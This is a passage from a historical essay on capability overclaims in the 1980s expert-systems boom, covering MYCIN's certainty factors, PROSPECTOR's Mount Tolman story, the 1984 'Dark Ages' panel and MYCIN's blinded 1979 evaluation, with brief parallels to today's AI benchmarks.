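# Overclaiming in the expert-systems boom of the 1980s and in AI evaluation today

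## What an expert system was and what counts as an overclaim

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying written rules that its builders obtained from human experts. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s on problems in chemistry and medicine. In the 1980s companies sold these programs, and tools for building them, often promising that the programs would match the specialists whose knowledge they contained. Many of these promises went beyond what tests had shown, and by the early 1990s little of the industry remained. The makers of today's AI systems also compare their products with human professionals, and support the comparison largely with scores on standard sets of test questions. Because the expert-systems boom is over, we can compare its claims with the evidence and see where they differed.

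Clifford, Jarke and Vassiliou (1983), in *A Short Introduction to Expert Systems*, defined an expert system as one that "attempts to act like a human expert in some limited application domain". *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter from the same period by the builders of the medical program MYCIN, defines it as a program designed to provide expert-level solutions to complex problems, to be understandable, and to accommodate new knowledge easily. Both definitions describe what the builders were trying to do, but the name "expert system" omits that qualification. A firm that used the name for a product therefore made an implicit claim about the product's quality before anyone had tested it.

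### How the programs worked

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules about the subject, and an inference engine, the general-purpose program that applies them. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints a typical rule in both program code and English. The rule is roughly that if an organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides. MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules. Because the rules were separate from the engine, the team could add or change one without rewriting the program.

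The engine can link rules into chains in two directions. Suppose the knowledge base contains "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data. Given A, it infers B, and from B it infers C. In backward chaining, it starts from the goal. To determine whether C is true, it looks for a rule that concludes C and finds one that requires B. It then looks for a rule that concludes B and finds one that requires A, so it prompts the user to say whether A is true.

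MYCIN worked mainly backward from the question it was trying to answer. According to *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975), it collected every rule bearing on the question and tried each one, stopping early only if a rule settled the answer with certainty. It asked the doctor only when the rules gave no answer, except for things like laboratory results, which it asked for first.

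Getting the rules out of the experts was called knowledge engineering. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, says that the knowledge engineer interviewed experts, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake back along the chain to the rule that caused it, and returned to the expert for a correction. According to Clifford and colleagues, a team usually had about three people, the first prototype took two or three months' work, and the whole development took five years on average. The corrections continued until the program roughly matched the expert and was ready for evaluation in the field. On this schedule, the builders could announce that the program agreed with their own expert well before any outsider had relied on it, and they may have tested that agreement on the same cases they used to make the corrections.

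The Stanford group removed the medical rules from MYCIN and named the remaining engine EMYCIN. This engine could run on rules about any subject. An expert system without its knowledge is called a shell, and the buyer has to supply the knowledge.

### A worked case

MYCIN advised on infections of the blood and on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The physicians who supplied its rules seldom spoke in certainties. They used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter by the MYCIN team, and so the team gave rules a certainty factor: a number from −1 (the conclusion is definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Three operations do most of the work:

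- A rule with several conditions is only as certain as the weakest of them.
- The certainty of a conclusion is that weakest value multiplied by the rule's own factor.
- When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, the combined strength is X + Y(1 − X).

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis. The stain of his spinal fluid showed no organisms, so the program had to infer which ones were likely to be causing the infection. To choose a treatment, it needed a list of organisms to treat, and to build that list it worked back to RULE545. This rule concludes, with a certainty factor of 0.75, that E. coli may be the cause if six conditions hold: the infection is meningitis, the stain shows no organisms, the infection is bacterial, the patient has no history of neurosurgery, he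 is more than ten days old, and he caught the infection in hospital.

Earlier rules had already concluded, with a certainty of 0.98, that the infection was bacterial. Only the hospital question was open. The program asked it, and the user answered yes. The weakest condition was therefore the 0.98, and the conclusion came out as

0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735

which the program printed as 0.74. A further rule, RULE557, which draws on the patient's white blood cell count, also pointed to E. coli and brought the total to 0.93. Working backward from that total, RULE557 must have contributed about 0.735 by itself:

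0.735 + 0.735 × (1 − 0.735) = 0.93

The result was far above 0.2, and MYCIN treated a finding as unknown only at or below that level. It put E. coli on the list with three other organisms and recommended ampicillin with gentamicin.

Before answering the hospital question, the user had typed WHY, and the program had printed RULE545 in readable English. Clifford and colleagues considered this ability to explain a conclusion a major advantage over conventional software. The advantage is real, but a printed rule does not show how often the rule has been right.

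Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article written around 1992, explains that a certainty factor stands for a change in belief, so the 0.93 does not mean that 93 of 100 such patients have E. coli. The formula for combining two rules is sound only if their evidence is independent, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. That is close to impossible with more than two competing conclusions, and MYCIN had dozens of organisms to choose among. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths at Chernobyl, and the model counts three pieces of evidence even if all three reports came from one source. The meningitis case has a mild form of the same problem, because RULE545 and RULE557 both depend on the finding that the infection is bacterial, and a mistake there would have inflated both contributions.

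The MYCIN team knew of several such weaknesses. Many factors mixed likelihood with danger. For example, the rule about Pseudomonas in burned patients carried extra weight because that organism is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. Weak rules also added up quickly, so that ten rules of 0.2 each gave a combined 0.89. Until about 1977, when the team changed how it combined opposing evidence, a single contrary rule of 0.8 could lower a conclusion from 0.999 to 0.199, just under the cut-off.

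In 1979 William Clancey and Gregory Cooper tested whether the exact numbers mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every factor rounded to a coarser scale. When they allowed only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but the recommended therapy changed in only three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes the smaller change in therapy to the subject matter, since one drug covers many organisms. A test that scored only the recommended therapy could therefore have passed a program whose diagnoses had changed in nearly every case.

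### From the laboratory to the market

Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic compounds from laboratory data, at Stanford in the mid-1960s, and work on MYCIN followed from 1972. The commercial boom ran from about 1980 to 1987. Its standard success story was XCON, which configured computer orders at the manufacturer DEC. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-system company in 1983, remembered about one new venture appearing each week. Feigenbaum campaigned for public money by presenting Japan's Fifth Generation computing project as an economic threat. In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative on the assumption that expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. At a 1984 conference that had begun to feel like a trade show, Drew McDermott of Yale warned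 that inflated expectations would "eventually result in disaster". DARPA abandoned the initiative's flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987. Companies meanwhile discovered that they had to hire new experts to maintain software meant to automate expertise. Word counts from a large collection of English texts, reported in Communications of the ACM, show that the phrase "expert system" fell out of use even faster than "artificial intelligence" during the 1990s.

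The systems that attract comparable claims today work differently. A large language model is a program that produces text after training on an enormous body of writing. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well, so there is no list of hand-written rules to inspect. An AI agent is a system in which such a model uses tools, such as a web browser or code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

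### The five parts of a capability claim

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a given task, under given conditions, at a given level. To check one, a reader needs five pieces of information: the system, the task, the conditions, the comparator (the person, group or method the system is judged against) and the level. Makers rarely supply all five. Davis and colleagues opened their 1975 report by stating that MYCIN "has begun to exhibit a high level of performance as a consultant" in choosing antibiotics for bacteremia, an infection of the blood. That statement is careful compared with later claims, but it still leaves out much of the information needed to check it.

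| Part | What the 1975 sentence gives | What a checkable claim would add |
|---|---|---|
| System | MYCIN | The version: about 200 rules in October 1975 |
| Task | Choosing antibiotics for bacteremia | Whether naming the right organism counts too |
| Conditions | Nothing | Which patients, who types the answers, how long it takes |
| Comparator | The role of "consultant" | Which doctors, working from what information |
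| Level | "High" | A score and the rule for marking it |

The man with meningitis was a real Stanford patient, but MYCIN played no part in his treatment, and the session ran to 43 numbered questions. Such a session is evidence about the advice the program computes from a patient's details. Only field evidence (results from real users doing real work) can show whether a doctor on a busy ward would sit through the questions or act on the answer.

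Comparing a program with experts is also difficult because experts disagree. In February 1976 Jan Aikins, a member of the MYCIN team, passed on a warning from Ken Vosti, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases, that even if the Stanford specialists agreed on the right certainty factors, specialists on the East Coast probably would not. Whether a program was "as good as an expert" could therefore depend on which experts it was compared with, even for the same patients.

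The system can change between the test and the sale. A vendor who cites MYCIN's results to sell a shell is describing a program the customer does not have, because the customer's rules have not been written yet. The same problem arises when a company tests a language model with one set of tools and sells it with another.

Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules are enough to match the decisions of highly capable professionals. He specified a comparison group and a level of performance but no particular system, task or conditions, so no single test could confirm or refute the claim.

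### When a claim becomes an overclaim

An overclaim is a capability claim stronger than the evidence its maker had when making it. The claim can exceed the evidence in any of the five parts: it may cover a wider task than the one tested, imply harder conditions or a stronger comparator than the test used, assert a higher level than the test showed, or refer to an untested version. A company that tries its program on five cases and announces that the program equals a specialist has overclaimed, even if a large trial later confirms the claim. Identifying an overclaim therefore requires dated documents that show what evidence the maker had at the time.

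Four other things are easy to confuse with an overclaim. The cases that follow are invented, and each sits near a boundary.

A forecast about what a system will do can turn out wrong without being an overclaim, but it may also imply a claim about what the system can do now. Suppose a salesman in 1985 tells a bank that a shell "will match your best loan officer once your rules are in". This implies that the shell can already hold and apply what a loan officer knows. If no customer has ever built a working loan system with it, the salesman has overclaimed, whatever later happens at the bank.

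An overclaim differs from fraud in what the speaker knows and intends. For example, engineers might spend a week correcting a program on twenty fault reports from a factory, and the sales director might then demonstrate it to a customer on the same twenty. If the director knows this and tells the customer that the cases are new, that is fraud. If the director has never considered that new cases might differ from old ones, and presents the demonstration as proof that the program can diagnose faults in general, it is only an overclaim. Someone reading a sales brochure forty years later usually cannot tell whether a claim was fraud or an overclaim, which is a good reason to leave motive out of the definition.

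Honest error is the reverse case, where the evidence was good but the claim was wrong. A hospital team tests its program on 100 new cases, has outside specialists mark the answers without knowing who gave them, and reports that 90 were acceptable. A year later it finds that a clerk had mixed up two columns and the true figure was 70. The team has not overclaimed. But if one of the markers had written before publication to say that some of the sheets looked wrong, and nobody had followed it up, reporting 90 without mentioning the doubt would have been a fairly mild overclaim, because the letter was part of the team's evidence.

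Mere enthusiasm, such as "The most exciting software we have ever built", contains nothing to check and commits its author to very little. "Like having a specialist on every ward" is harder to classify. It gives no score, but a hospital manager could reasonably take it to mean that ordinary ward staff will get advice as good as a specialist's. Read that way, it specifies a task, conditions, a comparator and a level. It seems fair to hold a vendor to that reading when the phrase appears in a brochure next to a price, but it would be pedantic to hold a researcher to it for a remark over dinner.

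## What vendors, laboratories and the press claimed

Edward Feigenbaum made probably the broadest claim of the boom, that a few hundred well-chosen rules can match a professional's judgement. According to Communications of the ACM, he held that once the knowledge engineer has corrected a program's rules, it soon works as well as the human expert. Decades later he still stood by the figure of a few hundred.

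The number was realistic, since the first release of XCON had 480 rules, about as many as MYCIN. But a rule count measures the size of a program, not the quality of its answers, and good results on blood infections do not show that a program would do well on bank loans. The claim was so general that a manager in any industry could take it to be about their own. Feigenbaum also had a commercial interest in it, since he co-founded three companies.

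### The Fifth Generation campaign

Feigenbaum's other major claim concerned Japan. Around 1980 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry was planning a ten-year, $500 million national project called Fifth Generation Computer Systems, and consulted Feigenbaum and other Western researchers. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that Feigenbaum gave an invited keynote at the project's public launch in Tokyo in 1981, where he praised its prospects and called for more international collaboration. Back home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

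In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck took the warning about Japan's AI project to the general public in *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was replacing raw materials as the source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had no choice but to dominate the computer industry and build a "knowledge industry". In their view, its AI project could therefore only be a bid to become "the dominant industrial power in the world", and if the bid succeeded the United States would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They concluded that America needed a large project of its own, for its defence as well as its economy.

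Most of this is a forecast about trade, which Feigenbaum and McCorduck could have gotten wrong without overclaiming. But their argument also depends on the claim that expert systems already worked well enough for a country to build an industry on them. If the method failed outside a few narrow fields, Japan could spend its $500 million without threatening anyone. The argument about wealth and raw materials does not show whether the method worked more widely. Garvey adds that the book misdescribed the project, which was basic research with no plans for commercial products.

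Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, challenged the technical premise in a hostile review that same year. He agreed that the Japanese ambitions were very large, but pointed out that 25 years earlier, leaders of American AI had described nearly the same goals as close to being achieved. He meant Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote in 1958 that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Readers who remembered this had good reason to ask what had changed. Feigenbaum could point to programs like MYCIN, which performed well on some narrow problems, but that success fell far short of industrial dominance.

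The campaign succeeded anyway. Within months, thirteen American corporations had formed a research consortium, the MCC, and DARPA had started its Strategic Computing Initiative. The European ESPRIT programme ($1.5 billion over five years) and Britain's Alvey project ($500 million) were part of the same wave of investment. When an interviewer later asked Feigenbaum whether the book had helped to start the DARPA programme, he said it had had "a huge influence" and had won over congressional staff. Garvey argues that AI researchers had lost the credibility to make promises after the disappointments of the 1960s, but that a foreign threat was just as effective. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that in the earlier period, researchers who fell short of one proposal felt they could not promise less in the next, "so they promised more".

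### What the buyers heard

While governments heard about Japan, companies heard that expert systems were easy to build and maintain. Peter Hart recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Peter Hart, part 2* (2018) that Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and others at Stanford formed Teknowledge, the first of many firms selling expert-system tools. To sell a shell, such a firm had to persuade customers that they could write the rules themselves.

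On a 1984 panel, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who designed XCON (then also called R1), described how that claim grew. The transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He said researchers liked to call expert systems easier to build than conventional programs, but often forgot the ending and said "easy". That removed the comparison, which a buyer could have checked by building the same thing both ways. McDermott suspected that some listeners had even concluded that a one-day tutorial was enough training. Clifford and colleagues had put the average development time at five years.

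*Smoke and Mirrors* (Martins, 1987), an attack on the industry in the magazine *Unix Review*, lists other claims that sellers made: that expert-system methods speed up development, that the tools are cost-effective, that knowledge engineering helps with complex applications, and that the finished programs are maintainable. Martins wanted to ridicule these claims and named no vendor, so the wording is probably his own. The list is still believable, because a firm could hardly sell an expert-system shell without implying most of it.

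The wall text of a mid-1980s museum exhibit, which survives as the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, said that "several hundred expert systems are currently used in industry" and that they improved accuracy and efficiency in tasks from canning soup to planning space missions. It did not explain what counted as use. Some descriptions of individual systems were careful. The one on a wind-shear warning program for airports called the program unfinished and described it as a backup for human controllers.

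The text on NAVEX, a NASA program that monitored a navigation console during the space shuttle's return to Earth, made the much bolder claim that one operator with NAVEX could run the console faster and more accurately than three could before. This claim is unusually complete because it specifies the system, the task, the basis for comparison and at least a rough level of improvement. But a visitor could not tell whether NASA had measured the improvement during real landings, in simulation or not at all.

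The exhibit also described the Dipmeter Advisor, a program from the oil-services company Schlumberger that interpreted measurements of rock layers in boreholes. The exhibit said that oil "was discovered below" a fault that the program had identified at 9,194 feet. This statement would be true even if somebody had run the program after the drillers found the oil, but most people would take it to mean that the program led the drillers to the oil.

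The table sorts these claims by the parts they left out.

| Claim | Who made it, and to whom | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred rules equal a professional | Feigenbaum, to researchers, funders and business | System, task, conditions |
| Expert systems are easy to build | Researchers, to companies, as John McDermott described it | Task, conditions (above all, who does the building), comparator |
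| Expert systems are maintainable | Sellers, to companies, as reported by Martins | System, conditions, comparator, level |
| Japan's project threatens American industry | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, to the public and government | For the claim about present technology: system, task, conditions, level |
| One operator with NAVEX outperforms three without it | A museum, to its visitors | Conditions, and any figures for the level |

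Conditions are missing from every row. Buyers needed that information more than any other, because their own conditions were bound to differ from the laboratory's.

### PROSPECTOR and the deposit at Mount Tolman

Martins complained that AI's promoters kept citing the same short list of successes, which included PROSPECTOR. Hart and Richard Duda built this mineral-exploration program in the 1970s at SRI International, a Californian research institute formerly part of Stanford. Its fame rests on one story. *PROSPECTOR*, in the online glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms*, gives the usual version, which is that in 1984 the program "was instrumental in discovering a molybdenum deposit worth 100 million dollars". (Molybdenum is a metal used to harden steel.) SRI's own web page for Hart, Duda and Einaudi (1978), *PROSPECTOR*, doesn't mention the money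 but says the program predicted a "hitherto unknown" deposit in Washington State.

The builders' early papers are much more modest. *Computer-Based Consultation System for Mineral Exploration* calls PROSPECTOR "experimental" and "intended ultimately" to give expert advice. *Preliminary Performance Analysis of the PROSPECTOR Consultant System for Mineral Exploration* reports tests on deposits that geologists already knew. It compares the program with the geologist who designed its model of that type of deposit, and states that the results measure how well the model captures the designer's intentions. A program could therefore do very well and still be wrong about the geology if the designer was wrong too. Gaschnig (1980), in *An Application of the Prospector System to DOE's National Uranium Resource Evaluation*, proposed a more practical criterion, usefulness to people who work in the field,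 and described a pilot study for the US Department of Energy.

PROSPECTOR used rules, as MYCIN did, but Hart disliked certainty factors and replaced them with probabilities. The method, called Bayesian inference, starts from how common something is before anyone has looked at the evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Hart quotes a mining industry saying that you have to look at a thousand prospects to find one worth mining, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a certain rock alteration is fifty times as common at sites worth mining as elsewhere. Finding it raises the odds to 50 to 999, a probability of just under 5%, so even with this strong evidence a randomly chosen site is probably worthless.

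At first, a geologist answered the program's questions about one site at a time. Then Kurt Konolige, a programmer on the project, realised that the program could take in all the data at once and so work from maps. The team laid a grid over a map of the area and gave the program the rock types, faults, geophysical survey results and stream-mud chemistry shown for each square. The program used its rules to score each square on how favourable it was to ore. The scores, shown in colour with red for the best squares, made a map of where to drill.

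The famous test used the Mount Tolman site. Hart says Alan Campbell, a geologist on the project, obtained a mining company's early exploration data, which companies normally keep secret. The team made a favourability map from the data and compared it with the known deposit. Hart says the match was almost too good to believe. The deposit had a large part and a small part with a barren strip between them, and the map showed all three. The team published a short account in Science, and newspapers and magazines covered it under headlines like "Prospector Discovers a Mine".

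Hart concedes that the headline was "not strictly accurate", because a mine already existed by the time of the test. He remembers a big open pit, probably in Idaho, and says the team checked its map against what many years of mining had revealed. According to site records, however, Mount Tolman is in Ferry County, Washington, on the Colville Indian Reservation, and had no open pit, so the headline was wrong about the mine as well as the discovery.

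Western Mining History's *Mount Tolman*, which reproduces US Geological Survey data, gives 1912 as the year of discovery. The Bear Creek Mining Company leased the property in 1964 and had drilled 45,000 feet there by 1976. The mining company AMAX took over in 1978 and drilled another 386,827 feet in about two years, for more than $10 million. It found 2.4 billion tons of ore. The ore was poor, with less than a tenth of one percent molybdenum sulfide, but there was enough of it to make Mount Tolman the third or fourth largest molybdenum deposit in the world. Johansen (1980) reported in July of that year that AMAX wanted to turn the mountain into a pit 1,200 feet deep, and that Colville traditionalists, to whom the mountain is sacred, were campaigning to stop it.

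The deposit was therefore not "hitherto unknown" in any ordinary sense, since two companies had drilled it before the account in Science appeared in 1982. At most, PROSPECTOR could have located parts of the ore body that the early exploration had missed. That would still be a real achievement, and AMAX's drilling was a good standard to judge it by, because the holes were only 61 metres apart. But the achievement depends on what data the program was given. Hart says the data came from before any diamond drilling. If so, they predated Bear Creek's twelve years on the site, or at least left out what Bear Creek had learned from its drill holes. If they included any of that, the program had more help than he remembers.

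Even by Hart's account, this was a test at one site, which was known to be rich. The barren strip is some evidence that the program could distinguish good ground from bad, but it does not show how many of the other 999 prospects the program would also have coloured red. An exploration company would want to know that when deciding where to spend its money. Hart also does not mention giving the same maps to a geologist, who might have drawn the same two patches.

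AMAX never built the mine. In October 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *Northwest Indian tribe strikes historic deal for mining its mountain* reported that the government was expected to approve the partnership between AMAX and the tribes within the month. But the two sides could not agree on a date to start mining, and AMAX gave up its lease in 1982. The Spokesman-Review's *Mountain of controversy* attributes this to the price of molybdenum, which fell from nearly $13 a pound to below $5 and stayed there for almost two decades. The two explanations are compatible, since a falling price gives a company good reason to delay mining. In 2006, when the price had recovered and the molybdenum was still unmined, the tribes called a referendum on lifting their moratorium on mining, as ICT also reported.

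The source of the "$100 million" figure is unknown. Hart puts no value on the deposit in his account, and the textbook glossary cites no source. The figure also doesn't match any estimate of what the site was worth. AMAX's plan would have recovered 727,260 tons of molybdenum sulfide, which is about 60% molybdenum by weight. That comes to some 870 million pounds of metal, worth about $11 billion at $13 a pound and over $4 billion even at $5. Company documents from the time put the tribes' royalties alone at nearly $4 billion over forty years. But if the figure means money that PROSPECTOR made for somebody, it is far too high, because nobody has earned anything from mining the molybdenum. It may be a round number from a magazine article that later writers copied.

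The story has continued to spread. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis lists a 2020 article from the journal *Mining Technology* that says PROSPECTOR "contributed greatly" to the discovery of the ore body. A book on the same list reports that tests of the program at known sites revealed "a 7% agreement", presumably a mistake for a 7% difference, since 7% agreement would be a very poor result.

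Hart is "pretty certain" that the Science article set off the whole boom in expert systems, but the boom was under way by about 1980, before the article appeared. The article probably did help to sell expert systems. The magazines reported the discovery but left out the conditions of the test.

### The "Dark Ages" panel

Some researchers worried about such stories well before the market turned. The panel on which John McDermott spoke took place at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott opened the panel with his warning of disaster and asked whether businesses and the military expected too much, and how much of this was the researchers' own fault.

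Roger Schank of Yale told a story about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park just for expert-systems companies. The developer thought it was terrific that a computer could hold everything a person knew and behave just like that person. Schank told him nobody knew how to do that yet. "No, but that's what expert systems are," the developer replied. Although he had a doctorate in biology, he had taken the name at face value.

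Schank was more worried about large companies than about what the newspapers printed. The companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. When these groups failed to deliver, he predicted, the companies' presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department, and the research money would disappear. He advised asking any company starting an AI effort, "When do you expect what?"

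B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought the trouble came from people seeing a few systems work and assuming that 30,000 rules on a faster machine would solve the remaining problems. He wanted researchers to list the problems they knew how to solve, let companies work on those, and state what each advance could not do.

Then a member of the audience asked the panel to name expert systems that had succeeded in operation in the previous five years. R1 did not count, he said, because it was "fast becoming ancient history", and he could not see any others. John McDermott offered three names from the slides he used in his talks: ACE, which diagnosed faults in telephone cables, CATS1, which did the same for locomotives, and the Drilling Advisor, for oil wells. But he had not worked on any of them and admitted that he did not know how the companies were using them. He had heard that they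 were improving and that the people working with them found them promising. He knew more about DEC, where a large number of salespeople were starting to use a second program and a factory was using part of a third.

McDermott's honest answer showed that he was relying on hearsay for systems outside DEC, although he had built the most successful expert system in the world and gave talks on the subject. Anyone who saw the slides but didn't hear the question would have counted three more successes. He expected the list to be long enough within a few years that "we're not embarrassed".

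McDermott did not believe that disappointment would lead to disaster. He went through four things that buyers might wrongly expect, and argued that none of them would cost AI its research funding:

- They might expect too much of what the systems could do. In his experience, though, people with a real problem to solve were cautious, and he was often the one proposing the grander system.
- They might think that a day's training was enough. But managers knew that hiring beginners was risky, and would not be shocked when the beginners were slow.
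- They might expect every project to succeed. As long as a reasonable fraction did, the others would hope for better luck next time.
- They might expect a system never to make mistakes. When it did, they would learn that experts make mistakes too.

He thought that in each case the disappointed buyer would become better informed and carry on. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science, partly agreed. He said the lay people he met had a vague faith that computers could do anything, but modest ideas about what one might do for them in particular. A member of the audience objected that companies did have high expectations, and were putting a lot of money into the very groups that had learned AI from a book and a tutorial. Another, from a Fortune 50 company with an AI group of four, said his firm was looking for small gains and was already replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems".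 Schank said he would like to follow that up in two years.

McDermott's argument is weakest where it assumes that better-informed buyers stay. Buyers did learn, much as he predicted, but many learned that the upkeep was not worth the money. His third point also depends on whether "a reasonable fraction" of projects succeeded. Nobody on the panel had that figure, and finding it would have required counting failures, which companies do not usually announce. Admittedly, he was talking about research funding, not sales of shells, and he was right that some of the systems were useful. But research funding also suffered when DARPA lost interest.

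### Gary Martins's attack

Martins criticized the industry with far less restraint. He published "The Overselling of Expert Systems" in the trade magazine Datamation in November 1984, a few months after the panel met, and returned to the subject in *Smoke and Mirrors* in 1987. By then he was calling the customers "suckers". He asked the field where its scientific literature, its technology and its real successes were.

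Martins answered the first by saying that there was no such literature, only "romantic and superficial fantasies". This was false, because the MYCIN team had published the flaws in its own certainty factors and SRI had published its tests of PROSPECTOR. These papers were more cautious than the advertising, and Martins would have found plenty in them to support his criticism.

On technology, he argued that the only new thing in expert systems was rule-based programming, and that business programmers had tried it in the 1960s under the name of decision tables and dropped it because it did not work. He wrote that every ordinary programming language has an IF...THEN statement, and he saw no reason to pay extra for a language that has nothing else. His argument leaves out the inference engine, which determines when to apply each rule. In an ordinary program the programmer has to work that out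 in advance. Still, he had a point about price, since a customer could buy an expensive toolkit and then not need it. Chandrasekaran had said at the panel that a company might analyse its problem for an expert system and then find that eighteen rules or a simple ordinary program would do, which he counted as a benefit of the exercise.

Martins made his strongest claims about the systems that promoters cited as successes. He named eight, among them MYCIN, XCON, PROSPECTOR and the Drilling Advisor, and warned that on closer inspection some would turn out not to exist or to be the remains of abandoned projects. He said most would never get past development and only a handful worked at all, after enormous expense. Closer inspection does support him on PROSPECTOR's most famous result, at least. But he did not say which of the eight did not exist, or give costs or dates for any of them, and he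 ignored XCON, which DEC was using every day, when he described AI projects as an "unbroken tradition" of buggy and unmaintainable programs. By the standard he wanted to apply to the vendors, he was overclaiming too. Neither he nor John McDermott had a count of how many systems companies had started and how many were still running.

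## Expert-level performance: the medical tests

Unlike most of the systems in the sales talks, the medical programs had been formally tested by comparing their advice with that of doctors. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter from the early 1980s, the MYCIN team wrote that only a few expert systems had been formally tested, and gave MYCIN and PROSPECTOR as the main examples. The medical tests were therefore some of the best evidence available that an expert system could perform like an expert.

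The team counted MYCIN's advice as correct, and as expert-level, if it agreed with the experts, even when the experts turned out to be mistaken. It decided against judging the advice by the organism that the laboratory eventually grew or by whether the patient recovered. If MYCIN recommended drugs against the four most likely bacteria and the laboratory then found a fifth that no specialist had expected, it would seem harsh to call the advice wrong. Recovery is a poor guide because some patients die on the best available treatment and others get better on the wrong one. However, a score based on agreement with experts is less informative when the experts disagree with one another.

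### Two early tests and a puzzling 75%

Edward Shortliffe ran the first test for his 1974 dissertation. Five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteremia and approved just under 75% of it. They complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout of questions and answers, and wondered how the program could. They also seemed to judge the program more strictly than they would have judged a human consultant. They worked in the hospital where the team had developed the program, so their approval was weak evidence of how well it would perform elsewhere.

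In the mid-1970s the team tried again with ten specialists, five of them from other centres, and gave them the patients' charts and a small fee. Some took more than a year to return the forms. The team had improved the rules considerably since 1974, but overall approval was again about 75%. These evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and one commented that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

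The team had wanted 90% approval before it offered MYCIN to hospital wards, but nobody knew what a good specialist would have scored on the same forms. MYCIN's 75% could have meant that the program was mediocre, or that specialists disagree so much that nobody could do better. To find out, the team had to give human doctors the same test.

### The blinded study of 1979

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on meningitis cases. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten patients from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. The team ran MYCIN, without changing the program, on a written summary of each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and hospital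 course up to the start of treatment.

Eight people at Stanford received the same summaries and prescribed for each patient. They were five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow in the same field, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. With MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

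Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. For each case they were to write down their own choice and then mark each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format. The evaluators did not know who had written which, or that one prescriber was a computer program. Ten prescribers, ten cases and eight evaluators gave 800 ratings.

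| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
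| Treating physicians | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first on individual ratings and tied with the treating physicians on majority verdicts. The treating physicians gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN prescribed more sparingly, and this is also why it failed to win a majority in three cases. In each of them it prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half the evaluators preferred a combination of two drugs. The evaluators split four to four in one of the three, so a single changed vote would have given MYCIN a majority in eight of the ten cases.

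The last column of the table uses a different standard, the organism that the laboratory eventually identified, and the doctors rank differently on it. Faculty member 5, the lowest-rated specialist, never missed a treatable organism, while faculty member 1, the best-rated human, missed one. Five of the seven misses by human prescribers came from a single patient with tuberculous meningitis, so this column would look very different if the physician choosing the cases had picked another patient.

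The study answered the question about the 75%. No Stanford specialist got more than 62.5% approval from colleagues elsewhere, so 90% had probably been out of reach for anyone. The team reasonably dropped that target, but doing so changed the claim. Approval of 90% would have meant that other specialists nearly always found the program's advice acceptable. MYCIN could match the Stanford faculty even while outside specialists rejected 35% of its prescriptions, as they did in the study.

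### What ten cases can bear

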